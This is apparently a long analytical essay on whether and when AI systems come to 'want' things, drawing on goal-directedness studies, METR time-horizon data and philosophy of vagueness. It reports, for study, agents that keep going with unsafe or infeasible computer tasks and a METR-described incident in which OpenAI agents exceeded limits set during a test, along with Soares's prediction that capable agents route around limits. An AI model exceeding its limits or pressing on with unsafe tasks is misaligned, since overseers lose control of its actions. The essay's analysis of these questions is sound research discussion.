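Soares counts chess programs as showing a little want-like behaviour, because they steer the board towards checkmate whatever the opponent plays. On that view, how much a system wants depends on the range of obstacles it can overcome, and a chess program overcomes only legal moves. A robot that had to finish its games in a crowded hall would also have to deal with other obstacles, such as pieces knocked to the floor. The link between skill and wanting should therefore be strongest for tasks in open surroundings and weak for tasks that a test designer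 has protected from interference.

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo took a middle position. He thought that suitably prompted and trained language models already wanted things in 2023, especially when they ran inside a scaffold, a program that repeatedly asks a model for its next step and carries it out. He saw wanting as a spectrum, and thought each of these additions moved a system further along it. This makes the start of wanting harder to date from a training record, because a developer can write a scaffold in a day, and that could move a system a long way along the spectrum without changing its parameters.

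### Measuring effort apart from skill

A model that fails at a task may lack the skill or may not be using it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and they measure it as

GD = (actual score − random score) / (full-use score − random score)

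The random score is what a system would get by choosing its actions at random. The full-use score is what the model would get if it used all its relevant skill. A model that makes full use of its skill gets a GD of 1, and one that does no better than chance gets 0.

Suppose a model must build the tallest possible tower from two of four blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. Two blocks chosen at random give an average height of 15 cm, and the best two give 17 cm. If the model measures heights well enough to average 16.8 cm but actually averages 16.2 cm, it achieves 1.2 cm of a possible 1.8 cm gain over chance, so its GD is about 0.67. A clumsier model that can average at most 16.2 cm, and does, has a GD of 1 because it makes full use of its ability.

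To estimate the full-use score, the researchers split each task into subtasks and tested the model on each one separately. For the tower, they asked it to estimate the height of a single block using a measuring action that is typically off by about 10%. The model could repeat the measurement any number of times, and averaging 16 readings cuts the typical error to about 2.5%. They recorded the model's errors, then simulated 10,000 attempts in which a builder with errors of that size always picked the two blocks that seemed tallest.

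| Task | What the model had to do |
|---|---|
| Information gathering | Build the tallest two-block tower, using noisy measurements |
| Cognitive effort | Given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers as equal as possible |
| Plan and execute | Build those two towers, although each action had a 20% chance of going wrong at random and a 20% chance of bringing an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia |
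| Combined | The same, without being told the heights |

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, on tasks with three, four or five blocks. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was a step towards building something than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure several times, and then built a poor tower without doing so.

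Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a goal-directedness score of 1. Despite random slips and distractions, they built as well on the plan-and-execute task as they did when building was all they had to do. This is a small example of the turning back that Soares describes. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building in isolation but no better than the other models at the larger task, so they scored lower. Across the eight models, skill at the subtasks had little to do with goal-directedness. This is the most direct evidence that a model's capacity to pursue a goal can differ from its propensity to do so.

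The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. This order also mostly matched the results of a test in which a tower of blocks collapsed and the model could rebuild it or give up, which suggests the score reflects something fairly stable about each model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" raised its performance, and telling it that its answer didn't matter lowered it, but even with encouragement it performed well below what its skill allowed.

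The measure covers only the goal stated in the prompt. As Everitt and colleagues point out, developers may also have trained the models to be brief or to finish promptly, and a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing that aim. A low score could therefore come from a weak want or from a competing one. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, accept that the method can, at least in principle, separate having a goal from being able to reach it. But they argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, partly because goals can be described at different levels of detail. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might be after that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger. A model that quickly builds a mediocre tower does badly if its goal is "the tallest tower" and very well if its goal is "a decent tower without fuss".

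The experiments took place in a single toy environment, and the models are now old. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* similarly checks the agent's skill first, using ordinary capability tests. It also uses probes to look for information about the goal in the agent's internal activity, before and after the agent reasons about what to do.

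*Just Do It!?* (2025) reports what looks like the opposite problem. It tested agents that operate a computer on tasks where a sensible assistant would stop or ask, and measured how often they continued without regard to whether the task was feasible, safe or reliable. The average rate was 80.8%. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest rates, 65.5% and 63.3%, and completed the undesirable action in 35.5% and 38.9% of cases. Models trained specifically to use computers continued in this way less often than general-purpose ones.

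An agent can put too little effort into a task and also never ask whether the task makes sense. Continuing with a task regardless of whether it makes sense isn't good evidence of a strong want. Psychologists call behaviour goal-directed when it depends on the value of the outcome, and habitual when it continues whether or not the outcome still has value. When an agent keeps following an instruction that has stopped making sense, its behaviour is closer to habit.

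### How long a task can a model finish?

The best-known record of skill at long tasks comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR times people on a set of tasks, runs each model about eight times on each, and fits an S-shaped curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time. One can write the curve as

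P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ)

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *k* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's 50% horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon as 27 minutes. These figures imply a gentle slope, with a *k* of about 0.58, on which the model would complete about 72% of one-hour tasks and about 30% of 20-hour tasks. The horizon is a point that METR picked on this slope, and the model can still complete some tasks beyond it. The choice of point also affects how progress looks, since Opus 4.5 set a record at 50% but did about as well as older models at 80%.

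*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists rounded time horizons for several models. GPT-3.5, which powered the original ChatGPT, managed tasks of about 30 seconds.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Doubling time since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | About 6 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | About 4 months |
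| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | About 3 months |

METR updated the series in November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added that those capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, but they fit the trend in the table.

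### Steady growth or steps?

The series looks more like steady growth that sped up once than a succession of jumps. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year, and perhaps faster since 2024. The post *metr time horizons now 10x year* puts the newer rate at a factor of about 10 a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. Its author expected growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027, but by November 2026 it apparently had not.

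The improvement from one model to the next can still look like a jump. The time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was about two and a half times that of Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier. But METR's 95% confidence interval for the newer model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which could mean hardly any improvement or a huge one. Cotra, who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the estimates had become so noisy because the test set contained few very long tasks, METR had often guessed how long people would need for them, and the newest models had solved nearly all the tasks in the set.

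The scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty barely rose with task length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much easier step than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. The rise from GPT-4 to o1 falls mostly in the easy stretch, so part of that tenfold gain comes from the uneven scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more broadly that no scale of AI capability has equal units, which leaves claims about big leaps and small increments without a firm basis.

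Gaps in the series of models can make a step appear where there is none, as gaps between checkpoints can. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, discusses a different measure, an index of general capability. He thinks one could argue from the released models alone for a single step at Anthropic's Claude Mythos, with ordinary progress before and after it. Adding the company's unreleased models shows a general acceleration instead.

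### Has want-like behaviour grown too?

If Soares is right, models that can finish week-long tasks should want more, in his sense, than models that could only manage four-minute ones. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) suggests an explanation for agents' failures that fits his argument. They struggle to string together long sequences of actions more than they lack the skill for single steps.

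An agent's time horizon, the length of task it has an even chance of finishing, can grow because the agent makes fewer errors or because it recovers from more of them. Only recovery resembles wanting. Suppose an agent errs on 1% of its steps, and any unrepaired error ends the task. If it repairs none of its errors, its time horizon is about 69 steps. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% raises the horizon to about 690 steps, and so does keeping the 1% error rate but repairing nine errors in ten. The horizon is the same in both cases, but only in the second does the agent keep returning to its target after something has gone wrong.

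METR's tasks also resemble the sealed-off chess game more than the crowded hall. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin repeats METR's own published list of ways its tasks differ from real work. A program scores the tasks, no other agents are involved, few tasks require careful use of limited resources, and few have penalties for mistakes. These conditions remove many of the obstacles that Soares's argument depends on.

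Models do much worse in real work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* estimates from company data that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolating from METR's series would give horizons 33 and 41 times as long. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents' success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing certain kinds of code. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which covers the November update, reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff judged none of them useful.

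Soares would predict the gap between models' performance on tests and at work if their steady pursuit of a target lagged behind their skill. But the gap could also arise because models are worse at jobs with vague instructions, or because training favoured tasks that a program can check. The horizon measurements don't show which explanation is right.

There is no comparable record of want-like behaviour, only scattered measurements of different things. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models over two months. The two that came closest to full goal-directedness were among the newest, but eight models are too few to show a trend, and the study's other evidence suggests that skill and effort vary separately. Fitted preferences are more consistent in larger models, but they did not change how hard models worked. The rates in *Just Do It!?* seem to depend at least as much on how developers trained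 a model as on how capable it is.

In August 2026 METR described an incident in which OpenAI's agents had gone beyond the limits set for them during a test. Soares's argument predicts that capable agents will treat such limits as obstacles and find ways round them. But Christiano's question still applies, because an agent that gets round a limit to do better on a test may be pursuing a goal of its own or may be pursuing the goal it was given too literally. The first explanation would be the better one only if the agent kept pursuing the same end under a different prompt.

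## What would a sudden change show about where wanting begins?

Researchers have no record of want-like behaviour long enough to show whether it jumps, but some of the capacities that go into pursuing a goal do jump. When one does, it is tempting to say that wanting began there. Step by step, the reasoning is:

1. A goal-directed capacity rises suddenly at some point in training.
2. The sudden rise marks a real division in nature, with a different kind of system on each side.
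3. "Wanting" refers to the real division that lies nearest to the way people use the word.
4. So wanting begins at the jump.

Perhaps a jump in training could make one answer about where wanting begins much better than the others, and the vagueness of "wants" would then matter much less. Something similar happened with whales. People once disagreed about whether whales were fish, and the way they used the word "fish" may not have settled it. Then biologists found that whales share their recent ancestors with other mammals, which made "no" a much better answer than "yes".

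Capacities sometimes jump, as the copying ability of the Pythia models suggests, though a jump might show only when a model gained a skill, not when it began tending to use it. Suppose, however, that the maze model suddenly begins to find its way back to the target whatever the researchers put in its path, which is a capacity very close to wanting. Suppose also that the jump remains when they change the scoring and save more copies of the model during training. The argument would still depend on the claims about nature and about the word "wanting".

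### Sudden beginnings and smooth causes

One reason to expect a real division is that wanting seems to have to be all or nothing. Philosophers debate the same idea about experience, meaning how things feel to a creature. Bayne, Hohwy and Owen hold that a creature either has a subjective point of view or lacks one. They compare this to membership of the United Nations, which, unlike health, doesn't come in degrees.

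Godfrey-Smith (2021), in *Gradualism and the Evolution of Experience*, describes a dilemma for people who think experience began suddenly. Senses and nervous systems evolved slowly. If experience switched on at one moment while the biology changed smoothly, experience would seem to be separate from the biology, which is dualism. A materialist therefore has to suppose that the biology changed suddenly too, in something like a phase transition. Godfrey-Smith accepts that this is possible in principle, but he would rather give up the idea that experience is all or nothing.

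He suspects that the idea comes largely from language, since phrases like "the lights are on" leave no room for a middle state. After biologists learned about viruses, which reproduce but have no metabolism of their own, it became more useful to think of life as a cluster of capacities that can occur separately. Before then, someone could have argued in a similar way that a thing must be either alive or not.

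How much of this applies to wanting depends on what wanting requires. If it requires feeling, the dilemma holds unchanged. Training changes a network's parameters in small steps, so anyone who believes that a feeling of wanting suddenly began at step 50,000 must either find an abrupt change in the network around then or treat the feeling as separate from the network.

On theories that require only a pattern of behaviour or a history of learning, wanting could start suddenly during a smooth change because someone chose a dividing line, as with legal adulthood. But people would have drawn that line rather than discovered it in nature, so it couldn't support the argument.

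An abrupt change inside the network would therefore remove an objection to the idea that wanting starts suddenly. It would not be evidence that wanting started then, because a network may go through many abrupt changes unrelated to wanting.

### Going from liquid to gas without boiling

Two states can be sharply divided under some conditions and not others, as boiling water shows. At ordinary pressure, water is liquid just below 100 °C and steam just above it, and it expands more than a thousandfold as it boils. At higher pressures, the boiling point is higher and the difference between the liquid and the steam is smaller. On the graph of pressure against temperature in OpenStax's *Phase Diagrams*, the line that separates liquid from gas ends at the critical point, at 374 °C and 218 times atmospheric pressure (about 22 megapascals). Beyond it, water has properties intermediate between those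 of a liquid and a gas.

Because the line ends, it is possible to go around it:

1. Take water at 20 °C and squeeze it to 250 times atmospheric pressure. It stays liquid.
2. Heat it to 400 °C at that pressure. It expands steadily, and no bubbles form.
3. Keep it at 400 °C and let the pressure fall back to normal. It goes on expanding.
4. Cool it to 120 °C. It is now ordinary steam.

Water can go from liquid to gas without boiling if its path goes around the critical point. LearnChemE's student demonstration, *Circumnavigating the Critical Point*, shows such a path, along which the liquid and vapour regions have no definite boundary. McKenzie (2025) concludes in *Emergence* that a discontinuity is not necessarily a qualitative difference. In his view, a liquid and a gas differ only in quantity, chiefly density, although the difference in density can be enormous.

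So the jump at 100 °C occurs on the usual path from liquid to gas, but other paths avoid it. Training has similar alternative paths, since Liu and colleagues and Kumar and colleagues removed the delay in grokking by changing the settings. If two copies of the maze model ended up pursuing the target equally well, but only one had jumped on the way, the jump could not be what separates a model that wants the target from one that doesn't.

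A sudden jump in training could still be useful, just as the line between water and steam is sharp and useful in a kitchen. If every method that developers used produced a jump at about the same stage, they could treat the jump as a boundary and seldom go wrong. But that boundary would hold only for those methods, and developers change their methods often.

Freezing is a better model of a real division. The molecules in ice sit in a repeating pattern, and those in liquid water don't. Nobody has found a way to get from one to the other without a transition, and physicists don't expect to, because a substance either has the pattern's symmetry or lacks it, whereas its density can take values in between. The equivalent for wanting would be a change that every network had to go through to start wanting, whatever its size, training data and settings. A steep curve in a single training run can't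 show that the change is unavoidable.

McKenzie adds that the link also fails in the other direction, since some systems take on new properties through a smooth crossover. Molten glass, for example, becomes a hard solid as it cools, without freezing at any particular temperature.

### What does the word refer to?

The claim that "wanting" refers to the nearest real division borrows from the philosopher David Lewis. Hilary Putnam had argued that if our words refer to whatever makes our best theory of the world true, they could refer to almost anything, because countless ways of matching words to things make a consistent theory true. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, Lewis (1983) replied that reference also depends on the things themselves, because some properties are more natural than others and therefore more "eligible" for words to refer to.

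One of Lewis's examples is a person doing sums. Saul Kripke invented "quaddition", which gives the same answers as addition for small numbers but gives 5 if any of the numbers is above a certain bound. If the person has never used a number that large, every sum they have done fits quaddition as well as it fits addition. Lewis thinks they still mean addition, because adding is doing the same thing every time and quadding is not. They could mean quaddition, but only by saying or thinking something that pointed to it.

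Lewis also gives a reason to think that sudden changes matter. He compares a cat called Bruce with the cat-shaped chunk of air and other matter that is always a few steps behind him. Bruce is easier to refer to than the chunk, partly because density and chemical composition change abruptly at his edges but not at the chunk's. By the same reasoning, an abrupt change in training might make one stage of a model's development a better candidate for what "wanting" refers to than the stages around it.

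This supports the argument, but Lewis's theory helps less than it first seems to. Lewis treats naturalness as a matter of degree. He draws a sharp line between perfectly natural properties and all others, but he thinks this line can't explain what our words mean, because most of them refer to properties that are far from perfectly natural. Wanting is not perfectly natural in the way that electric charge is, so the theory doesn't guarantee that wanting has a sharp boundary.

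A natural property also has to fit how people use the word "wants". Suppose the maze model improved suddenly because it had formed an internal map. The division between systems with and without maps may be real. But a newborn baby wants milk without having a map of anything, and most people would say that a satellite navigation system wants nothing, though it has an excellent map. If "wants" meant having a map, people would be wrong about many ordinary cases. Lewis expects some trade-off between naturalness and fit, and here the poor fit would probably count for more.

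There might also be no suitable division near the ordinary use of the word. In a LessWrong post, SJ argues that agency is not a natural kind, a category that reflects how the world is and not just our interests. On this view, calling something an agent summarises many facts about how it makes decisions, which works well for other people but may mislead us about AI systems. One reader replied that the standard for a natural kind was unclear, and that agency might be as natural as many concepts in biology. Another thought that evolution and reinforcement learning both make agency a natural concept, especially for organisms that can move, sense their surroundings and handle things. Neither reply implies that agency has a sharp boundary, since many biological categories have fuzzy ones.

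Philosophers also dispute whether naturalness should have this role. Two chapters of *A companion to David Lewis* look for alternatives. *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* (2015) finds that Lewis's use of naturalness has implausible commitments and considers variations on it, while *No Work For a Theory of Universals* (2015) explores how to account for reference, among other things, without natural properties.

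### When several divisions are equally near

Even if Lewis is right, training might produce several jumps. Suppose the maze model suddenly begins to plan its route at copy 40, to recover from wrong turns at copy 60, and to give up an easier reward for the target at copy 75. If these are equally natural places to draw the line, and each fits ordinary use about equally well, Lewis's theory would not favour any one of them.

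*Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (Fine, 1975) proposes a way to handle such words. Roughly, a vague sentence is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its words completely precise, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. If the acceptable ways of making "wants" precise are the cutoffs at copies 40, 60 and 75, the results are as follows.

| Sentence | Cutoff at 40 | Cutoff at 60 | Cutoff at 75 | Result |
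|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 30 wants the target | False | False | False | False |
| Copy 50 wants the target | True | False | False | Neither |
| Copy 80 wants the target | True | True | True | True |
| Copy 60 was the first to want it | False | True | False | Neither |
| Some copy was the first to want it | True | True | True | True |

The bottom two rows may explain some of the original argument's appeal. People feel that if copy 30 doesn't want the target and copy 80 does, one of the copies between them must have been the first to want it. On Fine's account they are right, but it doesn't follow that any particular copy can truly be called the first. Many people find that combination hard to accept. Those who reject it need another explanation of why it seems reasonable to look for the first copy even though nobody can find it.

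In this example every change is sudden, but "wants" is still vague because the changes happen at different times. A fourth sudden change, such as one in how consistently the model chooses between outcomes, could make the word vaguer.

### Borderline cases that nobody has built

Even a single jump, with every copy clearly on one side of it or the other, would not make the concept sharp, as Fine's paper also shows. He illustrates vagueness with an invented word, "nice", for whole numbers. A number is nice if it is greater than 15 and not nice if it is less than 13, and the rule leaves 13, 14 and 15 undecided.

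If a shop sells eggs only in boxes of 6, 12 and 24, the number in every box is clearly "nice" or clearly not, so nobody there has trouble applying the word. The rule still has a gap, though, and a box of 14 would fall into it. Fine calls a word extensionally vague if it has borderline cases and intensionally vague if it could have them. His example is "bald", which would still be intensionally vague if every man in the world were either hairy or completely hairless.

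A sudden jump in training affects which models exist, so it can eliminate actual borderline cases of wanting while leaving them possible. A sharp cutoff has to settle every possible case, so no record of trained models could establish one, however wide the gap between the models that clearly want things and those that clearly don't.

For example, Godfrey-Smith observes that no organism alive today has half a nervous system. An animal either has a recognisable one or lacks one, although nervous systems almost certainly evolved slowly. A biologist who studied only living animals could easily and wrongly conclude that there is a sharp boundary between having a nervous system and lacking one, because the intermediate cases have died out.

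The missing cases are much easier to produce with networks. Varma and colleagues found a few by looking for arithmetic networks in which memorising and generalising were evenly matched. To find a borderline case of goal pursuit, researchers could save more copies of the model around the jump, change the settings so that it learned more slowly, or try blending the parameters of copies from before and after the jump. Some of these attempts might fail, since a blend of two working networks often doesn't work at all. But a gap between existing models is strong evidence of a sharp starting point only if there are strong reasons to think that researchers couldn't fill it.

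The gap would still be useful while it lasted. Someone deciding how to treat existing models doesn't need a rule that also covers hypothetical ones, just as the shopkeeper can label every box without deciding about 14. If all deployed models were far from the borderline, people could disagree about where the line is and still agree about every model in use.

### How much is one jump worth?

A jump could also be evidence without being proof. Bayes' rule, which gives the effect of new evidence on a probability, shows roughly how strong it would be. On what one might call the threshold view, there is a real division between systems that want things and systems that don't, and training takes a model across it at one point. On the continuum view, wanting grows by degrees and there is no such division. Suppose that someone thinks these equally likely and then learns that a model's goal pursuit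 jumped. If the chance of seeing such a jump is 0.8 on the threshold view and 0.6 on the continuum view, the probability of the threshold view becomes

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.4 / 0.7 ≈ 0.57

The jump has moved this person only from 50% to 57%. The numbers are only illustrative. The probability of seeing a jump is less than 1 on the threshold view because a noisy test could blur a real jump. It is as high as 0.6 on the continuum view because networks often jump for other reasons, such as when they learn to add on a clock or to find three relevant bits among 50, and nobody thinks those networks want anything.

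The second figure matters most. If jumps were rare without wanting, so that their probability under the continuum view was only 0.1, the same observation would raise the probability of the threshold view to 89%. Two people can therefore disagree about what the same curve shows because they disagree about how common such curves are. Researchers could estimate how common they are by training the same kind of network, with the same settings, on many tasks that involve no goals, and counting how often its scores jump.

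Seeing the jump again would help only a little. Five independent jumps with the same odds would raise the probability of the threshold view to 81%, but five runs of the same kind of network with the same settings are not independent in the way the calculation requires. If the settings caused the first jump, they will probably cause the rest, whichever view is right.

### Changes that arrive together

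Bruce has a clear boundary because many properties change at the same place, which suggests that stronger evidence of a sharp start to wanting would show several indicators changing together. Suppose researchers track four indicators of wanting in the maze model: whether it returns to the target after an obstacle, pursues the target however they word the request, gives up something else for the target, and uses an internal representation of the target to guide its turns. Suppose they also divide training into 20 equal parts and find that all four indicators jump in the same part.

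If the four jumps were unrelated, the chance of their coinciding would be (1/20)³, or 1 in 8,000. If the threshold view is right, the chance might be 0.3, because some indicators could lag behind the rest. The coincidence would be overwhelming evidence for the threshold view if these were the only two possibilities, but the jumps could also have a more ordinary common cause. The developers might have changed the training data at that point, or the model might have learned to understand the instructions, which would improve its score on every test at once. If such a cause occurred in one run in ten, the evidence would be far weaker.

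| What the researchers see | Chance on the threshold view | Chance on the continuum view | Threshold view, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator jumps | 0.8 | 0.6 | 57% |
| Four jump together, with no shared cause on the continuum view | 0.3 | 0.000125 | Over 99.9% |
| Four jump together, with a dull shared cause in one run in ten | 0.3 | 0.1 | 75% |

Researchers would therefore spend most of their effort ruling out mundane causes. Tests of unrelated skills would help, because if the model's arithmetic improved at the same moment, the cause was probably something general. Researchers would also need to check whether the four indicators depend on one another. They could take a copy of the model from after the jump and delete only its representation of the target. If the model could still walk down corridors but no longer returned to the target, kept to it when researchers reworded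 the request or gave anything up for it, the indicators would share a mechanism related to the goal. If only one indicator failed, the model would have gained several separate abilities at about the same time. Bush and colleagues changed the plans of their Sokoban agent in a similar way, though only after training had finished.

No published result comes close to this standard. Several measures shifted together in the simulated foragers that Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained, but all of them measured behaviour, and learning to navigate could explain most of the shifts. Turner and colleagues reported an internal change alongside the rise in harmful answers, which would have been a better combination of measures, but Rao and colleagues later saw the behaviour change without the internal change.

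A jump would also be more persuasive if the indicators came from rival theories of wanting. If all four came from one theory, followers of other theories could accept that the jump happened but deny that it had anything to do with wanting. An interpretationist would look at how well a desire explains the model's behaviour, and Butlin would look at whether the model had learned from the later consequences of its actions. If both kinds of indicator jumped together, people who disagree about what wanting is could still agree about roughly when it began in that model.

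Researchers who saw a sudden change would not yet know whether it was like freezing or like boiling. To find out, they would have to train the model by other routes, with more data, different rewards or a different kind of network. If the indicators always appeared together, that would be a good reason to think they form a single kind of thing and that "wanting" could refer to it. If they appeared at different times on some routes, then they appeared together the first time only because of the route taken. On those other routes, the date when wanting began would depend on which theory was used.

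## What would a smooth change show about where wanting begins?

Suppose each saved copy of the maze model finds its way back to the target slightly more often than the one before, and the curve stays smooth however the researchers score it and however many copies they save. That record alone would not show that "wants" is a vague word, that even the early copies want the target a little, or that no copy ever really wants it.

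### Three tempting conclusions

If "wants" has borderline cases, a model that changes smoothly will probably pass through some of them, which would reveal vagueness the concept already had. Smooth change does not itself make a concept vague, just as growing up gradually does not make the legal age of adulthood less exact.

A smooth record is even compatible with the view that wanting is all or nothing. Godfrey-Smith points out that opponents of graded experience could accept all the gradations that Birch, Schnell and Clayton describe among animals, and say that these animals all clearly have experience and differ only in how rich it is. Someone could likewise say that the model began to want the target at some early copy and that its wanting has only grown richer since. The record would not contradict this, but it would not show when the wanting began either.

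Claiming that early copies of a model must want a little confuses having some amount of a quantity with being a weak example of a category. As Godfrey-Smith remarks, calling height a graded property is not an argument that many more people are tall. A 90 cm toddler has some height but is not slightly tall. Similarly, an untrained model moving at random might reach the target in 3% of its attempts, but we wouldn't call that a faint desire.

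The conclusion would follow if wanting were the quantity on the graph. Tononi and Koch's Integrated Information Theory treats experience this way, identifying it with a single measure of how integrated a system is, and Koch accepts that any amount above zero brings a tiny amount of experience. Godfrey-Smith prefers to explain experience by a cluster of features that are not themselves experience and may each have a separate history. If wanting is like that, an early copy could have several of the ingredients and no wanting. A gradual change can also start late. Godfrey-Smith notes that a feature such as working memory could have evolved slowly and still exist only in vertebrates, or only in mammals. Similarly, a model could come to want things gradually over the last tenth of its training.

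"Wanting a little" is also ambiguous. Spurrett (2018), in *The Descent of Preferences*, uses "preference" for an internal state that represents how valuable an outcome or action is. An animal's preferences can be more or less complete. It might rank foods in great detail but switch between foraging and other activities without using any preference. Its preferences can also be more or less consistent, since its rankings may change over time or form cycles. Spurrett distinguishes preferences from desires, which most theories treat as states of the whole agent that can help to justify what it does. An early copy of the model could therefore have a few unstable preferences and no desires.

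The third conclusion, that the final copy wants nothing, assumes that an untrained copy wants nothing and that no single training step can turn a system without wants into one with them. The second assumption also implies that if the final copy wants the target, so does the untrained copy, even though its parameters are random. The original argument would prove that no adult wants anything, because everyone grew by tiny steps from a fertilised egg. This is the paradox of the heap again, and it overlooks how small differences add up. If each of 100,000 steps raises a model's success rate by 0.001 percentage points, the rate goes from 0% to 100%.

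A better argument for the same conclusion is that late copies of the model only do more of what early ones did, such as predicting text, and that predicting is not wanting, however good the model gets at it. This argument depends on what kind of process prediction is, so it would be no stronger or weaker if the model's skill had jumped instead of improving smoothly.

### One smooth record, several dates

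Godfrey-Smith thinks the comparison with height is misleading in one respect. Height has a single scale, whereas experience may vary along many dimensions, with small differences on each. He compares it with biological complexity, which comes in degrees even though organisms have no single ranking, since one may have a more complex body and another a more complex life cycle. If wanting is graded along many dimensions too, followers of different theories will look at different dimensions of the same model.

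For example, suppose that researchers train the maze model to reach any of 50 objects, one per attempt, and keep ten checkpoints. They give each checkpoint three scores:

- **Sensitivity to consequences.** They repeat the training up to that point with the later rewards changed, and count the share of the model's choices that come out differently.
- **Causal use of a plan.** They decode the model's planned route from its internal activity, alter that activity so that it represents another route, and count how often the model takes the new one.
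- **Consistency of choices.** They put the model at junctions between a wide and a narrow corridor and count how often it takes the one that leads to the object. The object is down the wide corridor half of the time, so a model that ignored the object would score 50%.

| Checkpoint | Sensitivity to consequences | Causal use of a plan | Consistency of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0% | 50% |
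| 2 | 8% | 1% | 51% |
| 3 | 17% | 2% | 53% |
| 4 | 28% | 4% | 56% |
| 5 | 40% | 7% | 61% |
| 6 | 52% | 12% | 67% |
| 7 | 63% | 19% | 74% |
| 8 | 72% | 28% | 81% |
| 9 | 79% | 38% | 87% |
| 10 | 84% | 48% | 91% |

A rule based on learning might be that the model wants the object once most of its choices depend on the rewards that followed earlier choices. That rule puts the onset at checkpoint 6. Butlin, whose theory inspires the rule, would not give a date, because he thinks reinforcement learners become agents gradually. What counts as learning from consequences can also be hard to decide in animals. Godfrey-Smith describes sea anemones that become less bold after losing a fight, and asks whether they have learned that fighting is a bad idea. That problem is smaller with machines, because engineers know which learning rule they ran.

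A rule based on planning might require that a plan guide at least half of the model's choices. The last checkpoint reaches only 48%, so by this rule the model never wants anything, though a little more training would probably have changed that. If the rule required only a quarter, wanting would begin at checkpoint 8.

An interpretationist would ask when a desire for the object becomes the best explanation of what the model does. Suppose a simpler rival explanation is that the model just prefers wide corridors. The rival correctly predicts 80% of the model's choices at checkpoint 1, 70% at checkpoint 6 and 66% at checkpoint 7. The desire explanation predicts 67% at checkpoint 6 and 74% at checkpoint 7, so it becomes the better explanation at checkpoint 7. (This counts only accuracy, whereas Lederman and Mahowald also consider how widely an explanation applies and how easy it is to use.) If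 nobody had thought of the rival, the desire would have seemed the best explanation from checkpoint 2, when it first did better than guessing. On Lederman and Mahowald's view, dating the desire to checkpoint 2 would be a mistake about the model, not another acceptable date.

Depending on the criterion, the same data put the start of wanting at checkpoint 6, at checkpoint 7 or at no particular checkpoint. Saving 1,000 checkpoints instead of ten would make each date more exact but would not bring the dates closer together.

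All three scores rise throughout, so by Dung's rule for comparing systems each copy is ahead of the one before it. Comparing two models is harder. Suppose another finished model scores 60% for sensitivity, 85% for use of a plan and 75% for consistency. Its average is 73%, against 74% for checkpoint 10 of the first model. If plan use counts twice, the order reverses, with averages of 76% and 68%. The scores give no reason to prefer either weighting.

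### Is any line on a smooth curve arbitrary?

Sensitivity to consequences rises by 12 points between checkpoints 4 and 5 and by another 12 between checkpoints 5 and 6. Under the learning-based rule, wanting begins with the second rise, not the first. One could object that this is arbitrary, as any line on a smooth curve would be.

However, a theory can give a reason for drawing a line in a particular place. The interpretationist's date needed no pass mark, because it was the point where one explanation became better than another. Both explanations had changed smoothly, but there was still a definite point at which one became the better of the two.

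A smooth change in a model's tendencies can also make a large difference to what it eventually achieves. Suppose that the model is in a corridor that ends at the target and goes on for ever in the other direction. Each step takes it towards the target with probability *p* and away from it otherwise. If *p* is 0.52, the model is certain to reach the target eventually, however far away it starts. If *p* is 0.48 and it starts 50 steps away, its chance of ever arriving is about 2%:

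(0.48 / 0.52)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.018

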